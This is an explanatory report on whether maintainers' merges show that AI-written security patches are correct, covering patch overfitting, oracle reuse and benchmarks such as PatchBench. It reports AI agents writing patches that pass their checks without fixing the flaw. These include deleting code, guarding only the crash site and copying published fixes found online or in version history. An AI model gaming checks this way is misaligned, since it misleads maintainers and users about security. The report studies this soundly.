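# Does a Maintainer's Merge Show That an AI-Written Security Patch Is Correct?

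## What a correct security patch is and what a merge records

Anyone may read, reuse and propose changes to the source code of open-source software. When someone finds a security flaw, someone has to write a repair, and a person with authority over the project has to accept it. AI systems now write many of these repairs. The companies that run these systems often report their results as the number of repairs that projects accepted, which raises the question of how well acceptance shows that a repair works.

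### From a bug report to a merged fix

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an outsider can use to make a program do something harmful. In an invented example, a small library opens picture files in a format that allows up to 256 colours. Each file starts with the number of colours that follow. The library sets aside memory for 256 colours, then copies in as many as the file declares, without checking the number. If a file declares 300, the library writes 44 colours past the end of that memory, over whatever data is there. An attacker who chooses those 44 values carefully may be able to take control of the program that opened the picture.

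A researcher notices the missing check and builds a file with 300 colours that crashes the library. This file is a *proof of concept* (PoC), an input that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it. The researcher sends it to the project privately, because attackers could use a public report to exploit the vulnerability before a fix exists.

The crash happens later, when the drawing code uses the damaged data. The faulty logic is in the function that reads the colours, and programmers call it the *root cause*. Adding a check to the drawing code would stop this particular crash, but the library would still write past the end of its memory.

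The report then goes to an AI coding agent, a language model that can read and edit a project's files and run programs. The agent writes a *patch*, a change to the source code that repairs the flaw. The patched function refuses any file that declares more than 256 colours. The agent also adds a *regression test*, a short program that opens the PoC file and checks that the library returns an error instead of crashing. The project will run this test after every future change to catch the bug if it returns.

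The agent submits both pieces as a *pull request* (PR), a proposed code change that others can read and comment on. The project's servers run all its tests. A *maintainer*, someone with the authority to accept changes, reads the PR, perhaps asks for revisions, and then *merges* it, which makes it part of the project's main code. Most users get the fix only after the project publishes a new release and they install it.

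### Three conditions, three failures

A patch for the colour bug could pass all of this and still be wrong. The format might also allow animated pictures, in which each frame has its own list of colours, read by a second function. If the patch adds the check to only one function, an attacker can move the 300 colours to the second frame. The new code might also release the library's memory when it refuses a file, and the calling program, which cleans up after errors too, might then release the same memory again, which is itself a vulnerability. Or the agent might write "256 or more" instead of "more than 256", which would stop every legitimate picture with a full set of colours from opening.

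Each mishap breaks one of the conditions researchers set for a correct security patch. *SoK* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 79 papers on automated vulnerability repair, requires that a patch fix the given vulnerability, introduce no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserve the program's original functionality. A patch that fails the first condition is an *incomplete fix*. A patch that fails either of the others, by adding a flaw or breaking existing behaviour, causes what programmers call a *regression*, in which something that worked or was safe before a change stops working or becomes unsafe after it.

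These conditions are hard to meet. A patch must block every input an attacker might use to exploit the vulnerability, and the PoC is only one such input. Li and colleagues point out that vulnerability repair typically starts from a single PoC, whereas ordinary program repair typically has a suite of tests to work from. Preserving behaviour is also hard, because few projects have written down everything their software is supposed to do, and users may rely on behaviour that no test or manual covers. It is therefore unsurprising that people still checked patches by hand in 56 of the 79 surveyed papers, either alone or alongside automatic methods.

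The failures also combine. The password-manager company 1Password had two AI models write patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts the results into five outcomes:

- a complete fix that changes nothing else;
- a complete fix that wrongly alters the application's behaviour;
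- no fix;
- a complete fix that adds a new vulnerability;
- no fix, plus a new vulnerability.

Only a patch with the first outcome is fully correct. Some patches changed the program's behaviour in ways that were easy to overlook, such as altering how it parsed expressions or replacing a list of permitted inputs with a list of forbidden ones.

One of the six cases shows how closely an incomplete patch can resemble a correct one. Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, passed user input to an expression evaluator that could be made to run an attacker's code. Both models often responded by neutralising selected characters in the input. That may stop the malicious string in the PoC, but it leaves the dangerous evaluator in place, and a differently written string might still reach it. According to 1Password, the proper repair is to replace the evaluator with a safely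 restricted one.

An incomplete fix has a further cost, because the project will close the report and tell its users that upgrading protects them.

### What the maintainer's decision leaves behind

A merge records which lines changed, when they were merged, and which account accepted them. It usually doesn't record the maintainer's reasons, so the entry can look the same whether the maintainer reran the proof of concept and traced every path to the faulty function, or merged the patch because the code was tidy, the submitter had a good reputation, attackers already knew of the flaw, or many other reports were waiting.

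Maintainers' workload has grown a lot in a short time. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. By March 2026 some were getting hundreds at once. An ImageMagick maintainer, quoted in a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), said that reading and understanding one security report takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 100 reports take 50 to 100 hours before anyone writes or reviews any code. The people doing this work are mostly unpaid volunteers, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide to handling private vulnerability reports on GitHub.

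A ready-made patch may not reduce a maintainer's workload. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes an imbalance in which the contributor gets the credit and the maintainer has to maintain the code. This applies to easily generated fixes as much as to reports. Some overloaded maintainers will merge such a patch with little review, and others will leave it unread for months, so the lack of a merge is weak evidence that a patch is bad.

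### The campaigns of 2026 and what they count

This question became pressing in 2026 because finding vulnerabilities became easy before repairing them did. Alpha-Omega reports that the CVE program, which keeps the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, had published 88,601 entries in 2026 by 29 October, 125 percent more than by the same date in 2025. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update from the AI company Anthropic on its effort to find flaws in important software, identifies the limit on progress as how fast people can verify, disclose and patch what AI finds. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches.

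Several companies now scan many projects for flaws, report what they find and in some cases supply the fixes. Their published results look alike but measure quite different things.

In its first week, Patch the Planet, a campaign that the security firm Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, produced 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues (entries in a project's public list of problems) across 19 projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that 37 patches had already been merged. The merged work includes new tests, automatic security scanning, supply-chain tooling and features that maintainers had been meaning to add, so 37 is not a count of repaired vulnerabilities. The firm says its best contributions are arguably not bug or security fixes. Its engineers also worked alongside the models, so the count does not separate AI-written code from human-written code.

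The public tally is also incomplete because several projects take security reports only through private channels. At aiohttp, a Python networking library, the maintainers answered a private report by writing and merging all eight fixes themselves within hours. This was a good result for the campaign, but it gives no evidence about AI-written patches. A later running total from Trail of Bits covers 70 codebases and 2,036 reports of potential bugs. Of those reports, 466 have a merged fix, 213 have a proposed fix that is still open, and 1,357 have neither.

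In their pilot of MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft counted repaired vulnerabilities. MDASH is a scanning system that coordinates more than 100 specialised AI agents, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the two companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Seven Microsoft researchers checked the findings by hand, taking about two days per project, and worked out a suggested repair for each confirmed problem. By 15 November 2026 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99, 商傳媒 reports, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release. The 55 are therefore reports that maintainers acted on after receiving a suggested repair. Microsoft's separate work with MDASH on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, led to 38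 merged fixes from 59 bug reports, according to Zhang (2026) in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*.

Project Glasswing's nearest equivalent to a merge count is its "patched upstream" figure, which counts vulnerabilities fixed in the affected project's own code. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first public totals, for 22 May, of 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to 281 projects and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 to 680 projects and knew of 629 patched, which raised the share patched from 6 to 12 percent. That share reflects how many reports maintainers have dealt with so far. It does not measure how often patches succeed, let alone AI-written ones, because the figure covers vulnerabilities for which maintainers created and released fixes.

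Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched upstream" to mean that a patch landed after the report was sent. A finding can also meet this definition even if the report didn't prompt the patch or the patch doesn't work. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared an earlier dashboard total of 421 patched findings with Anthropic's itemised ledger and found only 202 marked as fixed there. Another 18 findings had a patch before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic also says that customers of its Claude Security tool used Claude to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, but those companies were fixing their own code, so the figure doesn't reflect any outside maintainer's judgement.

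The closest published figure to a count of merged AI security patches is for CodeMender, Google DeepMind's code-repair agent. The Hacker News (2025) quotes its developers as having "upstreamed 72 security fixes to open source projects" over six months. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) gives the same figure and adds that the company was gradually submitting patches faster, to ensure quality and respond to feedback from the open-source community.

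Since July 2026 Google has also attached CodeMender patches to reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free service that runs open-source programs on generated inputs to trigger failures. Kilian and Ingram (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing* that each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functionality tests before a maintainer sees it, and that for now a Google engineer also reviews it first. They don't say how many patches have been merged.

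### The question in precise form

All these figures count pull requests opened, fixes merged or releases shipped. To find out whether the patches are correct, someone has to separately test each merged one against the three conditions.

Suppose a campaign submits S security patches written by AI. Maintainers merge M of them, and C of the merged patches are correct, meaning they close the flaw, add no new one and keep the intended behaviour. The campaigns' announcements include at most S and M, which give the merge rate, M/S. A user of the software needs to know C/M, the share of merged patches that are correct. If maintainers merge 60 of 100 patches, the merge rate is 60 percent whether 45 or 20 of the merged patches are correct, but C/M is 75 percent in the first case and a third in the second.

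## Why a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

An AI-written security patch has usually passed every test the agent could run by the time a maintainer opens it. But each test checks the program on only one input, and a correct patch has to work on every input. Researchers who study automatic program repair therefore distinguish correct patches from *test-passing patches*, which they call "plausible". A test-passing patch passes every check that its author ran, but only some test-passing patches are correct.

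### Many edits pass and few are correct

In the picture library from the earlier example, the format allows 256 colours and the PoC file declares 300. Suppose that only one function reads colours, that the project's tests open ordinary pictures with up to 200 colours, and that the agent adds a test requiring the library to refuse the PoC. A patch that refuses any file declaring more than *k* colours passes all these tests for every *k* from 200 to 299. Of those 100 possible patches, only the one with *k* = 256 is correct. The 56 with a smaller *k* reject some legitimate pictures, and the 43 with a larger *k* still let an attacker write past the end of the memory.

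In terms of sets, let E be all the edits a repair tool could make, T the edits that pass the tests, and C the correct ones. If the tests are right, every correct patch passes them, so C ⊆ T ⊆ E. Running the tests narrows E down to T but doesn't help in choosing among the members of T. In the example, T has 100 members and C has one.

Better tests reduce T but not C. A test that opens a picture with exactly 256 colours rejects the 56 patches that are too strict, and a test with 257 colours rejects the 43 that are too lax. But neither test would catch a patch that misses the second function in the animated version of the format.

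A patch *overfits* its tests if it passes them but fails on other inputs. The term comes from machine learning, where a model can match its training data closely and do badly on new data. No programmer would choose *k* = 231, because the format's documentation gives the limit as 256. A repair tool also needs some source for this information besides the tests.

### How researchers found the problem

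Early repair tools, which had very little outside knowledge, made many small edits to a faulty program, ran the tests on each version and kept whatever passed. The best known, GenProg, used a search modelled on natural selection and edited C programs by deleting lines or copying them from elsewhere in the same program. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs.

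Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no reported patch gave the right output even on the tests that GenProg had used to accept it. Some of those tests ignored the program's output and checked only that it finished with exit code 0, which conventionally means "no error". Qi and colleagues found correct patches for 2 of the 105 bugs.

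Of the 110 GenProg patches that actually passed their tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Deletion is an easy way to pass when one test fails and few others exercise the code around it. It can also be dangerous: some of the patches removed critical checks or introduced new buffer overflows. The researchers also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found test-passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found test-passing patches for 18 and correct ones for 2. When the researchers added tests that exposed each wrong GenProg patch and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches.

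In an earlier experiment, people maintained GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. But a patch that deletes a feature can be very easy to read, and Qi and colleagues point out that nothing in the experiment indicates whether any participant thought the patches were wrong.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to measure how badly such patches overfit. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each of the six assignments had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a program analysis tool generated most of the other from a model solution. GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, built patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the other suite on the patched programs.

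Every patch in the comparison passed all the tests used to build it. For both tools, the median patch passed only 75 percent of the held-out tests, which the tool had never run. Giving the tools fewer tests made this overfitting worse. When a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. That is worrying for mature software, which normally passes nearly all its tests, although these were tiny programs written by beginning students. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own code, and the tools did no worse, so the problem seems to come from working towards a fixed set of tests, whether a person or a tool writes the patch.

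Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, came close to counting T and C directly. They studied two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real defects, with 16 different settings for which edits the tools could try. For 45 of the defects, no setting included a correct patch. They ran the tools for up to 12 hours on each of the other 24 and examined every test-passing patch they found. The table shows SPR's totals for two of the settings. The basic setting allowed the tool to insert only "equal" and "not equal" comparisons, while "richer conditions" also allowed others, such as "less than".

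| Programs and setting | Test-passing patches | Correct patches | Correct share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All except PHP, basic edits | 2,558 | 8 | 1 in 320 |
| All except PHP, richer conditions | 10,823 | 6 | 1 in 1,804 |
| PHP, basic edits | 197 | 15 | 1 in 13 |
| PHP, richer conditions | 330 | 13 | 1 in 25 |

Long and Rinard attribute PHP's better ratio to its 8,471 tests. No other program in the study had more than 773. The table also shows that a more capable tool can do worse. With richer conditions, more wrong patches passed the tests and the extra candidates used up search time, so SPR found fewer correct patches in its 12 hours.

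A tool doesn't pick from T at random, so these ratios are not error rates. Prophet ranked its candidates by how closely they resembled successful human patches. In the basic setting, its search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the 69 defects, and for 15 of those the first patch to pass the tests was correct. A modern language model has learned from far more human code than Prophet had, so it should choose a correct patch much more often than one time in 320. But that advantage comes from its training, and a passing test suite can't show whether the patch it chose is correct.

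### Why security makes this harder

An incomplete fix for an ordinary bug still helps some users, but an attacker will look for inputs that still trigger a security flaw, and a proof of concept (PoC) is a good starting point. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for variations on known PoCs by fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. Ten minutes of fuzzing close to the original attack produced a median of 33 new inputs that triggered the same flaw for each vulnerability.

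A flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library used by the Maven build tools, shows how small the remaining gap can be. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, describe how the library unpacked archives without checking where each file would land. An archive entry named `../escape.txt` could therefore write a file outside the intended directory. In 2016 the project added a check that the file's full path starts with the path of the intended directory. That stopped the reported attack and every longer chain of `../` that leads further up. But the check compared characters, and these two paths begin with the same ones:

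```
/tmp/x/target            the intended directory
/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f     where ../target_EVIL/f lands
```

An attacker could still write into any neighbouring directory whose name began with "target". The project fixed this in 2025 by resolving both paths to their standard form and including the separator after the directory name in the comparison. The developers had understood the weakness and put their 2016 check in the right place, but they had left out that separator, a single character, and rerunning the original attack would not have revealed the mistake.

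Memory flaws can also be hard to locate. To find them, developers often run a program with a *sanitizer*, a tool that stops the program at an invalid memory access and prints a report. The report includes the *crash stack*, the chain of function calls in progress at that moment. Functions that have already finished don't appear in the stack. In the picture library, a crash report might list the drawing code but omit the function that read too many colours, because that function had already returned.

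### A patch that rejects valid calls: PHP's range()

PHP's `range()` function returns a list of the values between two endpoints, which can be numbers, strings or one of each. For a mixed call such as `range(9.9, '0')`, PHP should convert the string and return a list of numbers.

PHP represents each type internally by a number, and `range()` added the two numbers to work out whether both endpoints were strings. In outline, the faulty code did this:

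```
if (type_a >= STRING or type_b >= STRING) {
    if (type_a + type_b < 2 * STRING)
        treat both endpoints as numbers
    else
        read both endpoints as text
}
```

For some mixed pairs the sum is too high, so the program reads something as text that isn't text and crashes. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give `range(9.9, [])` as the PoC, where the second endpoint is an empty list. They compare two patches, which differ mainly in what happens to a mixed pair:

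```
project's fix:     if (either endpoint is not text) treat both as numbers
defensive patch:   if (either endpoint is not text) throw a ValueError
```

The project's fix replaces the unreliable sum, while the defensive patch leaves it in place and adds a check just before the code that reads the text.

| Check | Project's fix | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|
| PoC, `range(9.9, [])` | no crash | no crash |
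| PHP's existing tests | pass | pass |
| New test, `range(9.9, '0')` | correct list | ValueError |

The defensive patch stops the crash but breaks valid calls, so any PHP program that relies on them will fail after an upgrade. A reviewer might easily like the patch because it is short and rejects suspicious input close to where the crash happens.

The two patches have different results only in the last row of the table. PHP's developers added the test in that row in the same commit as their fix, to record what the function should return. Le and colleagues call this a *developer's test* and collected such tests for 112 bugs in 84 projects. Of the patches Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, 90.2 percent passed the PoC check and 94.6 percent passed the existing tests, but only 60.7 percent passed the developer's test. Some patches that failed the developer's test may still be safe, because such a test can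 also enforce a project's own conventions.

### A guard in the wrong place: mruby's CVE-2022-1276

When an AI agent tried to fix a flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language, it focused on the wrong half of the program. The mruby compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then executes. The two halves share a rule for passing arguments to a function. Up to 14 arguments go into separate slots called registers. With 15 or more, the compiler must pack them all into one array, stored in a single register.

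An assignment to part of a string, where the program supplies positions and a new value, can break this rule. The compiler counts the ordinary arguments, but two more always follow, one for keyword arguments and one for the new value. It therefore has to start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but the faulty code started at 14.

With exactly 13, the steps are as follows:

1. The compiler sees 13 arguments, fewer than 14, and leaves them unpacked.
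2. The two extra arguments bring the total to 15.
3. The virtual machine sees 15 arguments and expects the first register to hold a packed array.
4. The register holds an ordinary argument instead. The virtual machine treats it as the location of an array and reads memory it shouldn't.

By step 4 the compiler has finished, so the crash stack contains only functions from the virtual machine. The public vulnerability record, Tenable's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), also describes an out-of-bounds read in `mrb_get_args`, the virtual machine's function for reading arguments. But the project fixed the bug in the compiler. According to the commit message in GitHub's *codegen.c*, arguments need packing at 13 too, because two more are coming.

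The agent's patch, which Shen and colleagues analyse, left the compiler alone:

```
compiler, before:          pack if there are 14 or more ordinary arguments
compiler, project's fix:   pack if there are 13 or more
virtual machine, agent:    before unpacking, check that the first register holds an array
```

The agent's check stops the proof-of-concept attack because the first argument in that attack isn't an array. Several other routines in the virtual machine also read arguments, but the agent didn't add checks to them. A similar assignment to part of an array still reads memory out of bounds.

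The patched program can also go wrong without crashing. If the first of the 13 arguments is an array, it passes the agent's check. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the assignment uses the wrong values. A sanitizer doesn't report this because the program never accesses invalid memory.

### Agents tend to edit where the program crashes

The mruby patch fits a wider pattern. Shen and colleagues tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, on SEC-bench. The benchmark contains 300 known C and C++ vulnerabilities, each with one PoC. Codex passed 97.3 percent of the tasks, and 81 percent of its patches changed a function on the crash stack.

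That 81 percent means little on its own, because the crash stack is often the right place for a fix. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, cite an earlier study in which roughly 60 percent of fixes changed a function on the stack. In SEC-bench, the developers' own fixes lie outside the stack in only 92 of the 300 tasks. Those 92 tasks are the informative ones, and in 64 percent of them (about 59), Codex still changed a function on the stack and passed the PoC check.

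These patches aren't all wrong, since a check at the crash site can be enough if every route to the flaw passes through that check. But the figure may understate how often agents patch the crash site when a vulnerability is new. By Shen and colleagues' measure of similarity, 22 percent of Codex's patches were near copies of the developers' published fixes. An agent that has memorized a published fix can edit the right function without working out the cause, but it can't do that for a newly discovered flaw, which has no published fix.

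A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong partly because of how agents work. According to Wang and colleagues, a typical agent looks for the fault, edits the code, runs the PoC and the project's tests, and repeats the cycle with any error messages until everything passes. The crash report leads the agent to the crash site, and an edit there is often enough to make everything pass.

Long inputs make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues studied 24 bugs that an earlier agent, PatchAgent, failed to fix in ten attempts each. For nine, it never examined the right place. For another nine, it looked at the right line, but other code it had collected led it to edit something else. For the remaining six, it edited the right line, but its patches failed to compile or didn't stop the crash.

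The same researchers built an agent, Kumushi, that gathers more evidence about a bug's cause before it edits the code. On 178 vulnerabilities, Kumushi and Codex showed no statistically significant difference on the automatic checks, even when these included new attacks generated by fuzzing. Security experts who didn't know which agent had written which patch then compared the two agents' patches for the 144 bugs where both had passed. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and judged the patches equal for 37. Kumushi's developers ran this comparison, so the size of its lead deserves some caution. Still, the experts found differences between patches that had passed every automatic check.

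Wang and colleagues note that human developers also fix symptoms rather than root causes, even in code they know well. The upstream fix is therefore an imperfect standard for judging an agent's patch, which can match that fix and share its mistake.

### Using the same evidence twice

The agent in that cycle uses the PoC to build its patch, and then somebody runs the same PoC to judge the patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this the *oracle-reuse problem*. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program behaved correctly.

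A check is informative to the extent that correct patches are more likely to pass it than wrong ones. If an agent keeps editing until the PoC no longer causes a crash, and only then submits the patch, every patch it submits will pass, whether right or wrong. Running the PoC again can catch a mistake in the agent's setup or a false report of success, but otherwise adds no evidence that the patch is correct. A check that played no part in building the patch can add evidence. If all correct patches and half of the wrong ones pass it, a pass doubles the odds that the patch is correct.

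The regression test a maintainer sees in an AI-written pull request is often the PoC in another form, as it was for the picture library. The agent ran that input while working and turned it into a test, which then passed on the project's servers. A maintainer could count these as three confirmations, though they all rest on one input. The project's older tests cover other behaviour, but the agent has usually run those too, and few of them may touch the code it changed.

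Smith and colleagues avoided the problem by withholding one test suite from the repair tools. Iranmanesh and colleagues do the same with attacks. In their system, a second agent attacks each patch, and in 41 percent of runs it found a different working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. Because the patching agent then has to revise the patch to block the new exploit too, the researchers base the final score on a separate set of attacks that neither agent has seen.

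Evidence is hard to keep separate when an agent can search the web. Le and colleagues gave one agent a known flaw in xz, a compression package for the Go language, and left its web tools on. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests, and the last one fetched the project's own fix. The agent's patch passed both the PoC and the developers' test, but the developers had written that test to accompany the fix it had read.

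## How often AI-written security patches are wrong before review

Several teams have measured how many AI-written patches are wrong, using checks the agents couldn't run while they worked: extra attacks, comparisons of program output, developers' tests or inspection by hand. Depending on the study, between 26 and 74 percent of patches were correct. The range is wide mainly because the teams chose different bugs and counted different things as errors.

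### How PatchBench judges a patch

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench after finding that Codex could pass nearly every SEC-bench task by blocking a single proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit. PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Each task starts from an old vulnerability with a known fix, which the researchers altered so that a model could not get the answer from the crash report or by remembering the fix.

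They kept only flaws whose fix lies outside the crash stack. They also recorded the chain of function calls when the program first reaches the code that needs fixing, and compared it with the chain at the crash. If F₁ and F₂ are the sets of functions in the two chains, their overlap is

ρ = |F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁ ∪ F₂|

and a task qualifies only if ρ is at most 1/2. A low overlap means that the mistake happens in a different part of the run from the crash, as it did in mruby.

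The researchers then moved each flaw into the newest version of the project it could be added to. They rewrote the surrounding code without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, so that the published fix would no longer fit. They also read every fix by hand and threw out tasks whose fix missed the root cause. In one, from the graphics library Skia, the recorded "fix" had only changed the format of the test inputs, so that the old PoC stopped working.

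PatchBench judges an agent's patch in six steps:

1. Two fuzzers run on the unpatched program for ten minutes each. One stays close to the PoC's path through the code, and the other explores more widely.
2. The researchers run every generated input on the unpatched program and on a copy with the reference fix. Inputs that crash only the unpatched program are further attacks on the same flaw. Inputs that crash neither are harmless.
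3. The agent's version must survive all the attacks, either by rejecting the input or by handling it properly.
4. It must run the harmless inputs without a sanitizer error.
5. It must produce the same output on them as the reference version, such as the same decoded values or the same files.
6. It must pass every project test that the reference version passes.

Step 5 uses the repaired program as the standard because a correct fix sometimes has to change what the program does. In mruby, for instance, some assignments that used to go wrong should work after the repair.

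### What the eleven agents achieved

Each agent got the code, the sanitizer report, the PoC and the commands to build and run the program, but no web access. The table shows the four best results. OpenHands is an open-source framework for running agents. Atlantis was one of the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, an automated repair contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Atlantis had a budget of $20 per task, while the others had $5.

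| Agent and model | Stops the PoC | Stops all attacks | Keeps behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

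Codex stopped the PoC in 207 of the 213 tasks and passed everything in 126. Shen and colleagues reviewed patches by hand and found that 7.1 percent of the Codex patches that passed everything, or about nine, fixed the root cause only partly. About 90 of the 207 patches that stopped the PoC, or 43 percent, were therefore wrong.

Maintainers usually see patches that have also passed the project's own tests. Codex failed those tests on 22 tasks. Even if the tests had filtered out 22 of the wrong patches, 68 of the remaining 185 (37 percent) would still be wrong.

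Of Codex's 81 failures, 41 were local checks near the place named in the sanitizer report. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but other inputs could carry the same bad values into different arrays. Other patches stopped the attacks but damaged the program's results. Claude Code rewrote a loop in assimp, a library that loads 3D models, which prevented an overflow but made the library return models with the wrong number of faces. Buttercup, another system from the AI Cyber Challenge, patched the network library nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

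The patches introduced new memory errors much less often than they changed the program's behaviour. On average, agents passed the sanitizer check on harmless inputs in 95.7 percent of tasks, but passed the output comparison in only 75.5 percent. Because an output comparison can reject correct patches, the researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only that check. None of them properly fixed the vulnerability.

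Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $15 per task increased its success rate only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent, and raising it to $25 brought no further gain. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved.

The flaws in PatchBench are harder to fix than typical memory flaws because it leaves out every flaw that developers fixed on the crash stack. In SEC-bench, fewer than a third of the tasks have fixes outside the stack. A maintainer who receives patches for both kinds of flaw should expect the same agent to be wrong less than 43 percent of the time.

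### Patches that resemble the published fix

Benchmarks of old bugs can also flatter agents, because a model may have read the developers' fix during training. To estimate how often this happens, Shen and colleagues scored the similarity between agents' patches on SEC-bench and the developers' own:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × B + 0.3 × K + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × D

B measures how many short sequences of code the two patches share, counting added and removed lines separately. K does the same but gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords. S compares the structure of the surrounding code, and D compares how data moves through it. The researchers treat a score above 0.75 as a sign of memorisation. They set that threshold using 100 pairs of patches that three security researchers had judged by eye. On 100 new pairs, the threshold produced no false positives, and only 1.1 percent of the pairs below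 it were close matches.

By this measure, between 22 and 28 percent of the patches from three leading agents were near copies. The rate was only 8 to 13 percent when the same models were given just the faulty code and no tools. Shen and colleagues suspect that the wider context helps a model recall the published fix. But an agent that can explore and run the program should also find the right repair more often, and two people who independently add the same missing check will write similar code. Some of the near copies therefore probably didn't come from memory, and DiffBLEU can't distinguish them from those that did.

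On PatchBench's altered tasks, the share of near copies fell to between 0 and 1.4 percent. In this respect, PatchBench is the better guide to the newly found flaws that AI campaigns report.

An agent can also look up an old fix, as one did on the web for the xz flaw. Le and colleagues saw an agent do this without a web search when they left the full version history available for bluemonday, a Go library that sanitizes HTML. Claude Code searched the history once for an earlier issue mentioned in the bug report, found a commit with the change it needed, and copied it almost line for line.

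### Stopping the crash and meeting the developers' test

Le and colleagues covered a wider range of software than Shen and colleagues, with 112 bugs, of which 62 are in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. To compare models, they gave the agent a description of the bug and the commands for building and testing the project, but no proof of concept (PoC). They could therefore test each patch against a PoC the agent had not seen, whereas the PatchBench agents had the PoC from the start.

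| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes the developer's test | Share of PoC-stopping patches that fail the developer's test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The last column is the closest to what a maintainer needs to know, and it improved by 11 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest. The pass rate on the projects' existing tests barely differed, at about 95 to 97 percent for all three models.

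Sonnet 4.0's results also depended on what information it was given. In Go, where a PoC is a short readable program, the share of patches that blocked the PoC rose from 69.4 to 95.2 percent when the agent could see it, but the share that passed the developer's test rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 percent. In C and C++, where most PoCs are raw data files, showing the agent the file changed neither figure. Giving it build and test commands raised the share of patches that blocked the PoC by 20 percentage points in C and C++ but made little difference in the other two languages.

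An agent with a readable proof of concept (PoC) and a working build can therefore stop nearly every reported crash without writing much better patches. Campaigns that scan for flaws usually have both, so a high PoC score from such a campaign is weak evidence of patch quality.

### Does failing a developer's test prove a patch wrong?

Suppose the developers of the picture library fix the colour bug and add a test that expects the error message "too many colours". An agent's patch that refuses the same files with the message "invalid file" would fail the test, even though it closes the flaw, adds no new one and still opens every legitimate picture. By contrast, rejecting the `range()` calls in PHP could break working programs. Someone has to read the failed test to tell which kind of failure it is.

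Some patches are recorded as failures for reasons unrelated to the fix. In Fiber, a Go web framework, Claude Code fixed the root cause and extended an existing test to cover the fix. The developers had edited the same lines of that test file, so the evaluation script couldn't merge the two versions and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues report that such collisions affected up to about 32 percent of cases in a full run. Their script now restores the original test files before adding the developers' version.

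They recommend reading the developer's-test score as a lower bound on patch quality. That holds when the developers' tests are too strict, but some are too lenient, and a wrong patch can pass those. Shen and colleagues found errors in about 7 percent of the patches that had passed their more demanding checks.

Of the 101 Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC, 33 failed the developer's test. If half of those 33 failed only over convention, the real error rate would be about 16 percent instead of 33. The study supports the claim that many patches that stop the PoC differ from what the developers wanted, but it doesn't show how many of them would harm a user.

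### The AI Cyber Challenge

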